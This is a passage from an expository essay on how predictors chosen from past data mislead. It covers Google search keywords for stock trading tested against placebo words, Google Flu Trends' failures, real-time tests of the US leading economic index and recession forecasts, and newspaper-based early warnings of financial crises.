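The best of the 400 placebos scored slightly less than the 2.97 that theory predicts for the best of 400 independent useless words. At least five placebos reached 2.3, the score of "debt" in the original study. A random sample of 98 placebos would therefore have at least a 76% chance of including one that did as well as "debt".

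"Debt" did less well in this version and was not among the three best of the original terms. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the averaging window from 2 to 30 weeks, the t-statistic for "debt" was typically between 1 and 2. The two stock indexes move closely together, and if worried searches really do precede falling prices, the effect should not depend much on the fund, the trading days or the window, even though this version changed all three at once.

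Researchers often vary a setting such as the length of the averaging window and treat a steady result as evidence against luck. Anyone using that check here would have favoured the wrong keyword, because "Moon Patrol" scored higher than "debt" across the range of windows and its score was more stable. The same luck affects every window, since ten-week and twelve-week averages lead to mostly the same trades.

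Placebo words also reveal a problem that a comparison with random trading misses. People's use of Google changed between 2004 and 2011. If new users searched for a wider range of things, any one word's share of searches would gradually fall, and the rule would buy more often than it sold. It would then profit from a rising market, whatever the word. This bias would affect trades based on searches for arcade games but not trades based on coin flips. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed give these changes in Google use as a reason for testing placebo words.

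The original terms differed from the placebos only in that their scores leaned positive. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed acknowledge this and say it agrees with earlier studies in which prices tended to fall back after searches rose. In 2014 they measured the effect by trading on every word in a list at once, with every window from 1 to 100 weeks. The placebo lists produced no consistent results. The original terms made a small profit, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and a t-statistic of 0.37. At that rate, a trader would need more than 180 years of data for the t-statistic to reach 1.64. The profit also stopped in 2011, the year the original sample ended.

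### Placebos that favoured the finance words

Moat, Curme and colleagues had already run their own placebo test, using visits to Wikipedia pages from December 2007 to April 2012. Trading on visits to 285 pages about economic concepts gave returns that averaged 1.10 standard deviations above random trading. The average was 0.50 for 30 pages about companies in the Dow and 0.04 for 233 pages about actors and filmmakers, although the actor and filmmaker pages had about four times as many visits as the economics pages. Trading on the economics pages did best in 2008, but it also beat random trading in 2009, 2010 and 2011.

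This finding is compatible with the arcade game results, because Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed compared the best words on each list, while Moat and colleagues compared averages. Finance words could do slightly better than others on average even if the best of them were indistinguishable from arcade game names that did well by chance.

However, the averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the statistical test treats the 285 pages as independent. Students probably look up many economics pages during the same weeks of term, so the rules often make the same trades. If the results of any two pages with no predictive power had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 285 such pages would have a standard deviation of about 0.55. An average of 1.10 would then be two standard deviations from zero, compared with nearly nineteen if the pages were independent. Visits to an actor's page depend more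 on that actor's films, so chance gains and losses across the 233 actor pages would mostly cancel out. A better placebo for economics would be another subject whose pages people read at the same times as each other.

Curme, Preis, Stanley and Moat came closer to this in *Quantifying the semantics of search behavior before stock market moves* (2014). In their earlier work, researchers had chosen the keywords themselves, according to the University of Warwick's *Google searches hold key to future market crashes*. For this study, an algorithm sorted the words of Wikipedia into topics such as food, architecture and cricket, and the researchers traded the S&P 500 on searches for thousands of these words between 2004 and 2012. Only business and politics did significantly better than random trading. The other topics served as placebo groups of related words, so this is stronger evidence than the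 comparison with actors. But the researchers had also considered many topics, and they attributed the success of politics to worry about the economy only after seeing the result.

The National describes a stricter test by a researcher named Fong, who found the search terms most closely correlated with the Dow in one year and used them to predict it the next. The terms that worked included "society", "cancer" and "home", while "debt" failed. Some words will pass such a test by chance if a researcher tries enough of them, and the ones that passed here look more like placebos than signs of investors' worry.

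Curme and colleagues also found that the predictive value of their search terms had "recently diminished", and suggested that automated traders had begun to use the same data. In 2013 Preis told Science News that the signal could become useless once many people knew about it. He also warned CNNMoney's readers that words like "debt" might no longer work and that the strategy needed new ones. But the profit on the original list stopped two years before the paper came out, so the paper's readers cannot have been the cause. Other traders may have discovered the signal on their own, but a simpler explanation is that the original profit was luck.

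### Search data against past prices

In 2013, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed fed all four word lists into a more sophisticated trading system, and none helped it predict the index significantly. The same system made steady though unspectacular profits with other keywords and other assets, which they took as confirmation that Google searches hold some predictive information. The paper does not list these keywords and refers readers to an internal report from Encelade Capital, Challet's firm, so readers could not check the choice of keywords as they could with the arcade games.

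In the 2014 paper, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed compared search data with past prices, which traders already have. They traded the companies in the S&P 100, using company names, stock tickers and some simple keywords of their own as search terms. A machine-learning system, recalibrated on about six months of data at a time, decided what to buy and sell. They ran it with search data, with past prices, and with both. The returns are after costs of two basis points (0.02%) per transaction.

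| Information given to the system | Average return per week | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Search data | 18.3 basis points | 2.93 |
| Past prices | 16.9 basis points | 2.72 |
| Both | 17.1 basis points | 2.73 |

The system did barely better with both searches and past prices than with prices alone, which suggests that searches added little useful information. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suspected that it might be learning to follow market trends whatever data they gave it, so they reduced each input to whether it was above or below its recent median. Past prices then did clearly better than searches, but other learning methods gave the opposite result. They challenged other researchers to beat past prices with weekly search data alone.

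Their own t-statistics of nearly 3 deserve the same caution as the one for "debt". They chose their keywords around 2013 and tested them on earlier years, and this time they report no placebo list. Their results with past prices partly make up for this, since they show that a trader could have earned almost the same return without choosing any keywords.

### Words chosen afresh every week

Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, tried recursive selection. They tested it on the Dow from January 2008 to March 2017, using Google Correlate, a service that found the searches whose volume most closely followed a given series. Each week, their program did the following:

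1. It asked Google Correlate for up to 100 search terms that had best matched the Dow over the past 208 weeks, with the searches running two weeks ahead of the index.
2. It fitted a linear regression to these terms, dropped the one that contributed least, and repeated this until it reached the number of terms that predicted best within the same 208 weeks.
3. It used the latest search volumes to predict the Dow one and two weeks ahead, then bought if the index was due to rise between those dates and sold short if it was not.

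The backtest returned 499%, against 61% for holding the Dow. The keyword "debt" returned 95%, nearly all of it between late 2008 and mid-2010. A rule based on company names returned 81%, and neither its return nor that of "debt" grew after 2012. A third rule, which used searches for stock tickers to spread money across the Dow's companies, returned 96%. For the two company-based rules, Zhong and Raghib used the Dow's March 2015 membership, although the test began in 2008. This gave those rules some benefit of hindsight, because companies that do badly may be dropped from the index, but both still returned far less than 499%.

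Zhong and Raghib estimate that a random trader would have had a 0.09% chance of beating their program. A researcher would have to try about 760 independent useless programs to have an even chance of finding one this good. Zhong and Raghib report trying four lengths for the window of past data, which is far too few to explain the result. However, they chose the length using the first part of the backtest, and the 499% return covers that part as well as the later test period. The return in the test period alone would be a fairer figure.

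The test also ignores trading costs. Two transactions every week, at the rate of two basis points each that Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed used, would reduce the 499% to about 390%. The strategy would have remained profitable at that rate, though an ordinary investor might have paid more.

The search data are harder to judge. Zhong and Raghib obtained the series after the events, so when their program simulated a choice in 2008, it chose from the terms that Google Correlate held years later. If Google had since added searches that became popular or removed some that died out, the program was choosing from a list that no trader had in 2008. Recursive selection protects against hindsight only if the list it selects from also existed at the time.

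The backtest also lacks the comparison with past prices. Google Correlate looked for searches that had followed the level of the Dow, and among so many searches some will closely match any smooth curve, even if they are unrelated to shares. The chosen terms could then be little more than a copy of the Dow's recent path, and the program would in effect be trading on past prices. Zhong and Raghib offer some evidence against pure coincidence. They asked 100 people to rate how closely terms were related to finance, and nine of the ten terms that the program kept most often scored higher than seven of the ten that it rejected most often. But searches for a favoured term such as "Wells Fargo Bank" may also respond to recent market moves, so the ratings cannot replace a test with prices alone.

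Nobody can settle the matter by running the same program on later years, because Google Correlate's data stopped in March 2017 and Google has since closed the service.

### Attempts to repeat the results

A user of Quantopian, a website for testing trading programs, coded the "debt" rule for the S&P 500 with a five-week average and trading costs, and roughly reproduced the original result, which makes a coding error unlikely. But the user chose "debt" because the paper had identified it as the most predictive term, so the test adds no new evidence about the word. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed report that, partly because of rounding in Google Trends, members of the site could not replicate the study until Preis and colleagues released their data. Google also draws a new sample of searches for its downloads, and *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) found a correlation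 of only 0.496 between two samples of the same series.

Studies of individual companies disagree on the direction of the effect. *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a 2021 paper, calls the conclusions of research on Google Trends and financial markets "inconsistent". It cites a study of Indian companies from 2012 to 2017 in which more searches were followed by higher returns over the next one or two weeks. The "debt" rule, by contrast, sells when searches rise. Both could be true, since people may search for a company because they want to buy its shares and for "debt" because they are worried. But researchers who can explain a result in either direction are more likely to find one by chance.

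Hindsight can also enter a backtest through the choice of stocks. BSIC's *Google Trends Sentiment Trading* (2025) tests another search-based strategy on individual American stocks over two five-year periods. It began with the 122 largest companies by current market value and kept the 82 that had search data. Some of those companies are among the largest now because their shares rose during the test periods, so a strategy that buys them has an advantage unrelated to searches.

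### What a placebo list can measure

To measure luck accurately, placebo words should resemble the real words in everything but meaning, including how often people use them and how quickly their use changes. Matching how quickly word use changes matters less for weekly stock returns, because one week's return does little to predict the next. It matters more for recessions, which last for months, so any slowly changing word count can line up with one by accident. Placebo words whose counts jump around from month to month would make such accidents look rarer than they are.

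A placebo word can also have a real link to the target. The list of ailments includes "depression", and the list of arcade games includes "Breakout", which traders also use for a price that leaves its usual range. Paul Gao, an economist who helped create the FEARS index of worried searches, told Science News that people who feel good "don't search for words like flu or pharmacy". If so, searches for ailments might reflect investors' mood, and "bone cancer" would be easier to defend as a predictor than the arcade game "Moon Patrol".

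A word that fails to beat the placebos may still help predict returns. If trading on searches for a word had a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4, its expected t-statistic over seven years would be only about 1.1, and it would have a 5% chance of beating the 2.7 of "Moon Patrol". For an even chance, the true Sharpe ratio would have to be about 1. Since luck alone produces scores as high as that of "debt", there is no reason to single out that word, but the placebo test cannot rule out that searches for "debt" carried a little information about the market.

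## How predictors chosen on past data fared on new data

The surest way to test predictors chosen on past data is to publish forecasts made with them and wait for the outcomes. Google did this with a flu estimate built from search terms, and American economists have done it for decades with an index of economic indicators.

### Forty-five terms out of fifty million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, usually about two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the current share from people's searches. According to Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) in *The Parable of Google Flu*, Google's developers looked through 50 million search terms for the best matches to 1,152 CDC data points, and built the model on 45 terms.

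The number of candidates alone does not explain what went wrong. The best-of-$N$ formula gives an expected t-statistic of about 5.6 for the best of 50 million useless terms. With 1,152 independent data points, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16 with the flu figures, too weak to be of much use. But flu rises every winter and falls every spring, and so does interest in many other things. If this seasonal pattern meant that the 1,152 points held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the best useless term would reach a correlation of about 0.9.

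The developers found that searches about high school basketball matched the CDC figures closely, and they removed these and other seasonal terms by hand. Lazer and colleagues argue that the basketball searches should have been a warning that the method was overfitting. Removing terms by hand catches only the ones that look out of place. Searches for cough medicine may rise every winter whether or not much flu is going around, but they would not look out of place on a list of flu terms.

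In 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it completely. Lazer and colleagues call this first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Flu and winter had coincided in the years used to build the model, so a test on those years could not have shown whether the search terms were tracking flu or winter.

Google updated its Flu Trends model in 2009 and did not change it again until October 2013. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double the CDC's figures in the 2012–13 season.

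Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a forecast that used no search data, only CDC figures already published and the usual seasonal pattern. They also combined the two. The errors are in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Earlier CDC figures and seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| Both, with a correction for recent Flu Trends errors | 0.232 |

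Google Flu Trends had an average error 56% larger than the forecast without searches. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Flu Trends did. But adding Flu Trends to the CDC figures reduced the error by a quarter, so the searches did contain information that those figures lacked.

The combined forecast works because the errors of Flu Trends persisted from week to week. If the latest CDC report shows that Google's estimate was a point too high, this week's estimate is probably too high as well, and a forecaster can lower it. The model keeps re-estimating the size of this correction and the weight of each source, and none of the 45 terms has to be replaced.

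However, Lazer and colleagues designed this repair after seeing the errors, so its 0.232 comes from a backtest, while the 0.486 comes from live forecasts. A forecaster could have applied the same standard methods in 2011, but would have had to expect errors of this kind. Google's own changes in October 2013 do not seem to have been enough, since the follow-up paper on the next season is titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

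### Poor terms or a changing search engine

Flu Trends could have failed because some of its search terms never had much to do with flu, or because people began to search differently after Google chose them. The 2009 miss suggests that some terms were poor from the start. The pandemic came soon after the launch, which left little time for search habits to change, and terms that track winter would probably miss an outbreak in another season. But people may also search differently when a new disease is in the news, so the choice of terms may not fully explain the miss.

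Poorly chosen terms are a less likely explanation for the errors after 2011. A term that only tracks winter gives much the same estimate every year, which is too high when flu is mild and too low when it is severe. It would be unlikely to overestimate flu in nearly every week for two years.

Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search service are a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who looked up flu might then search for flu treatments at Google's suggestion. Flu Trends relied on how common its terms were relative to other searches, so these extra searches would have raised its estimates even if flu had not increased. The June 2011 change came two months before the long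 run of overestimates began. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, also closely tracked Flu Trends' errors.

Selection in hindsight weakens this evidence too. The researchers found those searches with Google Correlate, much as Google's developers had found the basketball searches. Google also announced 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012 alone, so anyone looking for a change shortly before an error would almost certainly find one.

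The most common explanation for the errors at the time was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues reply that one season's panic cannot explain more than two years of errors, and that the 2009 version had performed well during earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. But the 2009 version did not exist in 2005, so its success during the bird flu scare was only in a backtest.

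To tell how much each cause contributed, a researcher would need to know when each of the 45 terms stopped following the CDC figures. A term that failed as soon as the model went live was probably a poor choice, while one that worked until mid-2011 was more likely affected by a change at Google. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the company never published the list. Lazer and colleagues suspect that it even disguised the few examples in its papers, since these do not seem strongly related to flu. The evidence supports attributing much of the 2009 miss to the choice of terms and much of the later error to changes in searching, but it is not enough to measure either contribution.

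### The leading index as published and as revised

The US index of leading economic indicators allows a cleaner comparison, although it does not use text. It combines about ten series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy, such as building permits, share prices and new orders. The Department of Commerce published it from 1968 until the Conference Board, a business research organisation, took it over in the mid-1990s.

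Past values of the index change when statistical agencies correct the underlying figures using better data, or when the publisher replaces components and recalculates the index's history. An economist who tests a recent version on the recession of 1973 may therefore be using components that the publisher chose knowing about that recession.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index as it was published at the time. For their companion chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), they assembled a dataset of more than 70,000 entries containing every estimate of the index published since 1968. The December 1968 vintage, for example, covers January 1959 to October 1968. They re-estimated their forecasting equation on each vintage in turn and predicted industrial production at each date. The revised index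 helped to predict production, but the index as published at the time did not. They suggested that changes in the index's components were the likely reason.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, repeated the comparison with a different model. They worked at the Conference Board, which had an interest in the answer. Instead of industrial production alone, they predicted growth in the coincident index, which combines production with employment, income and sales to measure the current state of the economy. For forecasts one month ahead, their equation is

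$$g_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,g_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i\,\ell_{t-i}$$

Here $g$ is growth in the coincident index, $\ell$ is growth in the leading index, and $k$ is the number of past values the model uses. Leaving out the $\ell$ terms gives a benchmark forecast. McGuckin and Ozyildirim ran 36 versions, forecasting one, three or six months ahead and measuring growth over different periods. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 100,000.

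| Forecast period | Without the leading index | With the revised index | With the index as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1988 | 10.935 | 6.884 (37% lower) | 10.106 (8% lower) |
| 1989–2002 | 3.723 | 2.968 (20% lower) | 3.342 (10% lower) |

From 1968 to 1988, the years Diebold and Rudebusch studied, a forecaster could have gained only about a fifth of the improvement that the revised index appears to offer. In the later period, a forecaster could have gained about half.

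Even these modest gains may be overstated. In 24 of the 36 versions, part of the predicted growth has already happened by the time the forecast is made. For instance, a forecast of nine-month growth made one month ahead covers eight months that are already over. In the versions without this overlap, the index as published reduced the error of six-month forecasts by 4% from 1968 to 1988, compared with 37% for the revised index.

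McGuckin and Ozyildirim also reproduced the earlier negative result when they used Diebold and Rudebusch's model. They therefore attribute the disagreement to the choice of model, and argue that the index is better suited to predicting growth over several months than to predicting monthly levels or changes.

### Changed components or corrected data

The difference between the revised index and the index as published could come from new components or from corrected data. To separate the two, McGuckin and Ozyildirim rebuilt the index twice from the figures available in each month from 1989 on, once using the 1989 list of components throughout and once using the 1996 list. The percentages show how much each version changed the average squared error compared with using no leading index.

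| Components and period | Revised data | Data available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 list, 1989–1996 | −27% | −16% |
| 1996 list, 1989–1996 | −21% | −17% |
| 1989 list, 1989–2002 | −14% | +2% |
| 1996 list, 1989–2002 | −15% | −12% |

The components are the same in the first row, but revised data still made the index look considerably better than it was at the time. These revisions alone account for about 40% of the apparent gain.

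On the years 1989 to 1996, the 1996 list did barely better than the old one with the data available at the time, and worse with revised data. If the Conference Board had chosen the new list to fit recent history, it should have done clearly better. There were also other reasons to change components over the history of the index: agencies stopped producing some series, better measures of the same thing became available, and research drew attention to the money supply and interest rates. However, McGuckin and Ozyildirim concede that the 1996 list removed two false alarms from the history of the index, and that they cannot rule out some selection for fit.

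Over the full period to 2002, the new list did much better than the old one with real-time data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim take this as evidence that the 1996 change improved real-time forecasts and was not just a better fit to history. But nobody had the 1996 list before 1996, so most of this test is a backtest. Subtracting the 1989–1996 results from the totals gives rough figures for 1997 to 2002. In those years, forecasts with the new list had about the same error as forecasts with no leading index, while the old list made the error about 45% larger. Replacing the old list was therefore a good decision, but the new list's average advantage over using no index came entirely from years that the people who chose it had already seen. Six years with one recession are too little data to show that the new list was useless.

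McGuckin and Ozyildirim could not extend this comparison to the years before 1989, because the electronic archive of component data begins that year. They found that changing the components did little to worsen the test results after 1989, but it may still explain the much larger gap from 1968 to 1988, as Diebold and Rudebusch suspected.

Later real-time studies are more favourable to the index, though not for every target. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, found that from 1989 to 2009 the index reduced the squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10% to 15% but did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. These results are almost the reverse of what the two earlier teams found.

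Part of the explanation may be that earlier researchers combined the leading index as published with final figures for past production or past values of the coincident index. This gave the benchmark forecast information that nobody had at the time. In *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the published version of their study, Heij and colleagues warn that such a mixture obscures what the index can predict. They report a correlation of only 0.55 between first and final figures for monthly growth in the coincident index. Using later data can therefore hide a useful predictor if the data go into the benchmark forecast, or make a useless predictor look useful if they go into the forecast being tested.

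Dovern and Ziegler (2008), in *Predicting Growth Rates and Recessions*, also used real-time data. They found that almost all the US indicators they tried improved short-run growth forecasts, but the results were mixed for recessions and for growth a year ahead.

### Seven indicators and the recession of 1990

James Stock and Mark Watson built a recession index in early 1989 and published it every month from that May. A recession began soon afterward. They had chosen seven leading indicators from a list of 55, using a statistical procedure and data from January 1959 to September 1988. Three of the seven were based on interest rates. They used these indicators to forecast growth over the next six months and the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later.

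The recession index did well on past data. In 251 months it put the probability of recession below 25%, and only four of those forecasts were for months that turned out to be in recession. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, warn that choosing a few series from many makes such a record a limited guide to performance on new data.

From October 1988 to April 1990, the growth forecast was more accurate on new data than it had been on past data, with an average error of 1.13 percentage points compared with 2.32. The estimated probability of a recession rose to 32% in March 1989, when interest rates were high, then fell, and no recession began in that period.

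The next recession began after July 1990. The index had put the probability of a recession at 5% in June, and that probability never rose above 14% that year. In August the model predicted that activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but it fell at a rate of 7.3%. The average error from May 1990 to April 1991 was 4.96 points, more than twice the error on past data. The model did detect the recession once it had begun. Its estimated probability that the economy was currently in recession reached 28% with October's data and 80% with November's.

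Stock and Watson then looked for the cause of the model's failure. Reasonable changes to their definition of a recession made almost no difference, and corrected data typically changed the growth forecasts by less than 0.4 points. Excess complexity was not the cause either, because simpler models with the same seven indicators and far fewer estimated parameters made errors about as large. The remaining explanation was the choice of indicators.

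The interest-rate indicators had worked before because of how earlier recessions began. In the months before the downturns of 1973, 1980 and 1981, one-year Treasury bonds yielded between 0.6 and 1.6 points more than ten-year bonds, a common sign of tight monetary policy. In July 1990 they yielded 0.38 points less. The 1990 downturn came with a sharp fall in consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Persian Gulf.

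Stock and Watson then openly used hindsight to choose indicators, as analysts do without noticing when they choose keywords after the fact. They listed 15 indicators, leaving out interest rates and exchange rates and including several that had done well in 1990, such as consumer expectations and share prices. They tried all 16,383 combinations of up to seven indicators and took the one that best fitted the data up to September 1988. If they had used it in 1990, it would have given a recession probability of 84% in July and at least 89% in each of the next three months.

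But the same index would have given hardly any warning of the recessions that began in 1969 and 1973, and only ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981. A forecaster comparing the two indexes in 1989 would have had good reason to prefer the original. Stock and Watson repeated the search with interest rates and exchange rates back on the list, which still included the indicators that succeeded in 1990. Past data alone would still have led a forecaster to the wrong indicators, because 14 of the 15 combinations that best fitted the earlier data had typical errors of more than six points in mid-1990.

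Some economists had objected in advance. Kenneth Wallis, in a comment printed with the paper, notes that in 1989 Christopher Sims had questioned the heavy reliance on interest rates. That same year, Victor Zarnowitz and Phillip Braun had questioned the use of the exchange rate and the omission of an indicator that tracks slow deliveries by suppliers. Wallis thinks events largely proved them right. The warning about interest rates held up well, but the slow-deliveries indicator on its own gave a worse forecast in mid-1990 than Stock and Watson's index did.

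### How much a live record can settle

New data can show that a predictor depends on a pattern that happened to hold throughout the sample, such as flu arriving in winter or tight monetary policy coming before a recession. They also prevent the forecaster from quietly changing the predictors after seeing the result.

But live records grow slowly. The US economy had seven peaks followed by recessions between April 1960 and December 2000, so a forecaster who wants to test an index on three new recessions should expect to wait about 20 years. Until then, it is easy to give one result too much weight. If a good index warns of 80% of recessions and a useless one warns of 20%, an economist who thinks a new index is equally likely to be either should still give it a 20% chance of being good after it misses one recession. Counting monthly or weekly forecasts overstates the evidence they add. Stock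 and Watson's 19 good months included no recession, and the 108 weeks of Flu Trends estimates covered only two flu seasons.

A failed forecast also rarely has only one possible cause. Poorly chosen predictors, a change in behaviour and a change in data collection can all produce the same error, so nobody can be sure why search keywords stopped producing stock-market profits in 2011. Stock and Watson could narrow down the cause because they had published their indicators and could rerun their model with different ones. Researchers studying Flu Trends did not have its list of search terms, so they could not run the same test.

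These two cases are also not a random sample of forecasts. Flu Trends became famous partly because it failed, and a search-based flu estimate slightly better than the CDC's old figures would have attracted less attention. The cases show that a choice made on past data can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. Estimating that would require a register of forecasting methods, compiled before the results were known and including the methods that nobody later found interesting.

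## Predicting financial crises from newspapers

A monthly count of articles containing "financial crisis" can score well in a backtest even if it never rises before a crisis starts. The phrase names the event, so journalists use it heavily once a crisis is under way. Crises also tend to last, so a forecaster who sees the count jump in the first month of a crisis and predicts that the country will still be in crisis six months later will usually be right.

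### A count that names the crisis

Suppose a country has two crises in 240 months, each lasting 24 months. Every month, a forecaster predicts whether the country will be in crisis six months later, and answers yes if the count is high. The count is high in all 48 crisis months. It is also high in one calm month in twelve, but no more often just before a crisis than in other calm months, so it gives no advance warning.

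The correct answer is yes in 48 months, made up of the six months before each of the two crises and the first 18 months of each crisis. The count is high in all 36 of those crisis months and in one of the 12 months before a crisis. In the other 192 months the correct answer is no, and the count gives 12 false alarms in the closing months of the two crises and 15 in calm months.

Researchers often score such forecasts by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" month has a higher reading than a randomly chosen "no" month, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. If the count can only be high or normal, then

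$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - f}{2}$$

where $h$ is the share of "yes" months in which the count is high and $f$ is the same share for "no" months.

| Months in the test | "Yes" months with a high count | "No" months with a high count | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 37 of 48 | 27 of 192 | 0.82 |
| Only months before or between crises | 1 of 12 | 15 of 180 | 0.50 |

The count's apparent skill disappears when the months after onset are dropped. A forecaster who ignored newspapers and predicted that the present state would continue would score 0.84 over all months. That rule is a fairer benchmark than guessing. Its score would rise to 0.90 if each crisis lasted four years, with no gain in foresight. With the example's original crisis lengths, its score would fall to 0.69 for forecasts a year ahead and 0.38 for forecasts two years ahead, by which time every crisis would be over.

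The months after onset can also make an indicator look worse than it is. Bussiere and Fratzscher (2002), in *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises*, used economic data to predict whether emerging markets would have a currency crisis in the next 12 months. A standard yes-or-no model labels both calm months and the aftermath of a crisis "no". In their 20 core countries, growth averaged 5.95% in calm periods, 3.92% in the year before a crisis and −0.47% in the year after. Together, calm periods and the aftermath average 4.38%, so slow growth before a crisis hardly stands out. Bussiere and Fratzscher call this "post-crisis bias". A count of the phrase "financial crisis" would also look worse under that labelling, because it stays high in months when the correct answer is no.

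Bussiere and Fratzscher describe two remedies, dropping the months after onset or fitting a model with three states (calm, approaching crisis, and crisis or recovery). They prefer the second because it keeps information about how economies recover. Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) use the first remedy for banking crises, excluding the crisis years and the three years after each crisis.

### How three studies chose their words

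Three papers have tested text against long lists of past crises. *News-Based Sentiment Indicators* (Huang, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measured moods such as fear in the Financial Times. *A thousand words tell more than just numbers* (Ristolainen, Roukka and Nyberg, 2024) used nearly 150 years of headlines. *Identifying Financial Crises Using Machine Learning on Textual Data* (Chen, DeHaven and colleagues, 2023), from the Federal Reserve, mainly used the Economic Outlook, a twice-yearly report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

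| Study | Main text | Choice of words | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Over 3 million articles, 1980–2019, 20 countries | Researchers chose seed words; an algorithm added related words using text to 2018 | Fixed warning rule applied to crises before 1999 |
| Ristolainen and colleagues | 171,711 headlines from six newspapers, 1870–2016, 17 countries | An algorithm found 110 topics in all the headlines at once | Random omission of years; also yearly re-estimation from 1900 |
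| Chen and colleagues | OECD reports, 24 countries | 881 terms from the reports of 1967–1980 | Model fitted to 1981–2004 and tested on 2005–2012 |

Chen and colleagues did the most to keep hindsight out of the vocabulary. To prevent terms like "mortgage-backed securities" from driving the results, they kept only terms that appeared in the reports on all seven countries then available and at least 50 times in total. They also removed items such as dates and units by hand. The ordinary words in a list this old can still describe a new kind of crisis. In 2008, "bank" and "credit" raised the model's estimated probability that the United States was in crisis. In early 2020 the estimate rose to nearly 50%, mainly because of terms like "government", "financial difficulties" and "unemployment".

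Ristolainen and colleagues removed names and kept a word only if it occurred in each of three periods (1870–1919, 1920–1969 and 1970–2016) and in headlines about at least eight countries. These rules prevent the algorithm from building a topic around "subprime" and "Lehman". The researchers chose the number of topics by how coherent and distinct the topics were, and the algorithm did not use the crisis dates, so nobody tuned the topics to predict crises.

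The method still uses some later knowledge. A forecaster in 1900 could not have known which words would still be in use after 1970, or how often "banking" and "scandal" would appear together over the next century. Re-estimating the topics at each date would remove this problem. The researchers also collected up to 200 articles per newspaper, country and year, taking those that a search engine ranked as most relevant in 2020. These choices have no obvious link to the timing of crises, so any bias from them is probably smaller than the bias from picking crisis words by hand.

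After 2008, Huang and colleagues hand-picked seed words for concepts that they thought would be more common in financial news before crises. For each seed word, their algorithm then added the 15 words that the Financial Times used in the most similar contexts. It added words such as "credit crunch", "meltdown" and "liquidity crunch" to "financial crisis", and words such as "jihadism" and "avian influenza" to the "risk" seeds.

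A word that hardly anyone used in the 1980s adds little to a count from that decade. "Credit crunch" could matter more, because the phrase is older but its close association with "financial crisis" may come largely from 2008. Huang and colleagues list changing language as a limitation because a fixed set of words could miss shifts in mood. A backtest that uses a list based partly on later language could also count warnings that a forecaster at the time would not have known to look for.

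### Warnings before onset

Huang and colleagues tested whether their indices rose before crises began. They recorded a warning when an index was more than two standard deviations above its average over the previous 24 months, and counted it as correct if a crisis started within the next 24 months. They ignored warnings between the start and the peak of a crisis, so detecting a crisis already in progress did not count as predicting it. They note that including those warnings would "significantly improve the results".

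They scored each index with the F2 measure, which combines precision ($P$, the share of warnings followed by a crisis) with recall ($R$, the share of crises preceded by a warning) and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

They also tested 23 seed words separately, each with its related words.

| Seed word | F2 score |
|---|---|
| "warn" | 0.51 |
| "say" | 0.49 |
| "may" | 0.47 |
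| Average of all 23 | 0.45 |
| "financial crisis" | 0.44 |
| "recession" | 0.38 |

Before onset, "financial crisis" did slightly worse than "say". Neither "say" nor "may" is a pure placebo, because journalists quote more people and hedge more when they are uncertain, and the words related to "say" include "warn". But an analyst who picked "financial crisis" in hindsight would have gained nothing over these everyday words. For crises starting within three months, the phrase scored 0.10, slightly above the average of 0.08.

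The broader indices do better, but their scores are hard to interpret. The summary results give the "crisis" index an F2 of 0.58 and a recall of 100%, while the country-by-country results give it an aggregate F2 of 0.46 and a score of zero for Venezuela. That zero is inconsistent with 100% recall, which would require a warning before every crisis, so the lower aggregate is safer to use. An alarm that never stopped would score 0.56 in a country with one crisis every ten years and 0.36 in a country with one every twenty, so a score of 0.46 need not reflect any foresight.

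For comparison, Huang and colleagues built 100 indices from random words, and these indices scored 0.39 on average. They did not use the spread of those scores, which would show how often random words reach 0.46. Rises in positive and negative words gave about equally good warnings. Huang and colleagues suggest that positive language may reflect excessive optimism before a crash. This is plausible, but it means that almost any change in tone before a crisis would seem to confirm the method.

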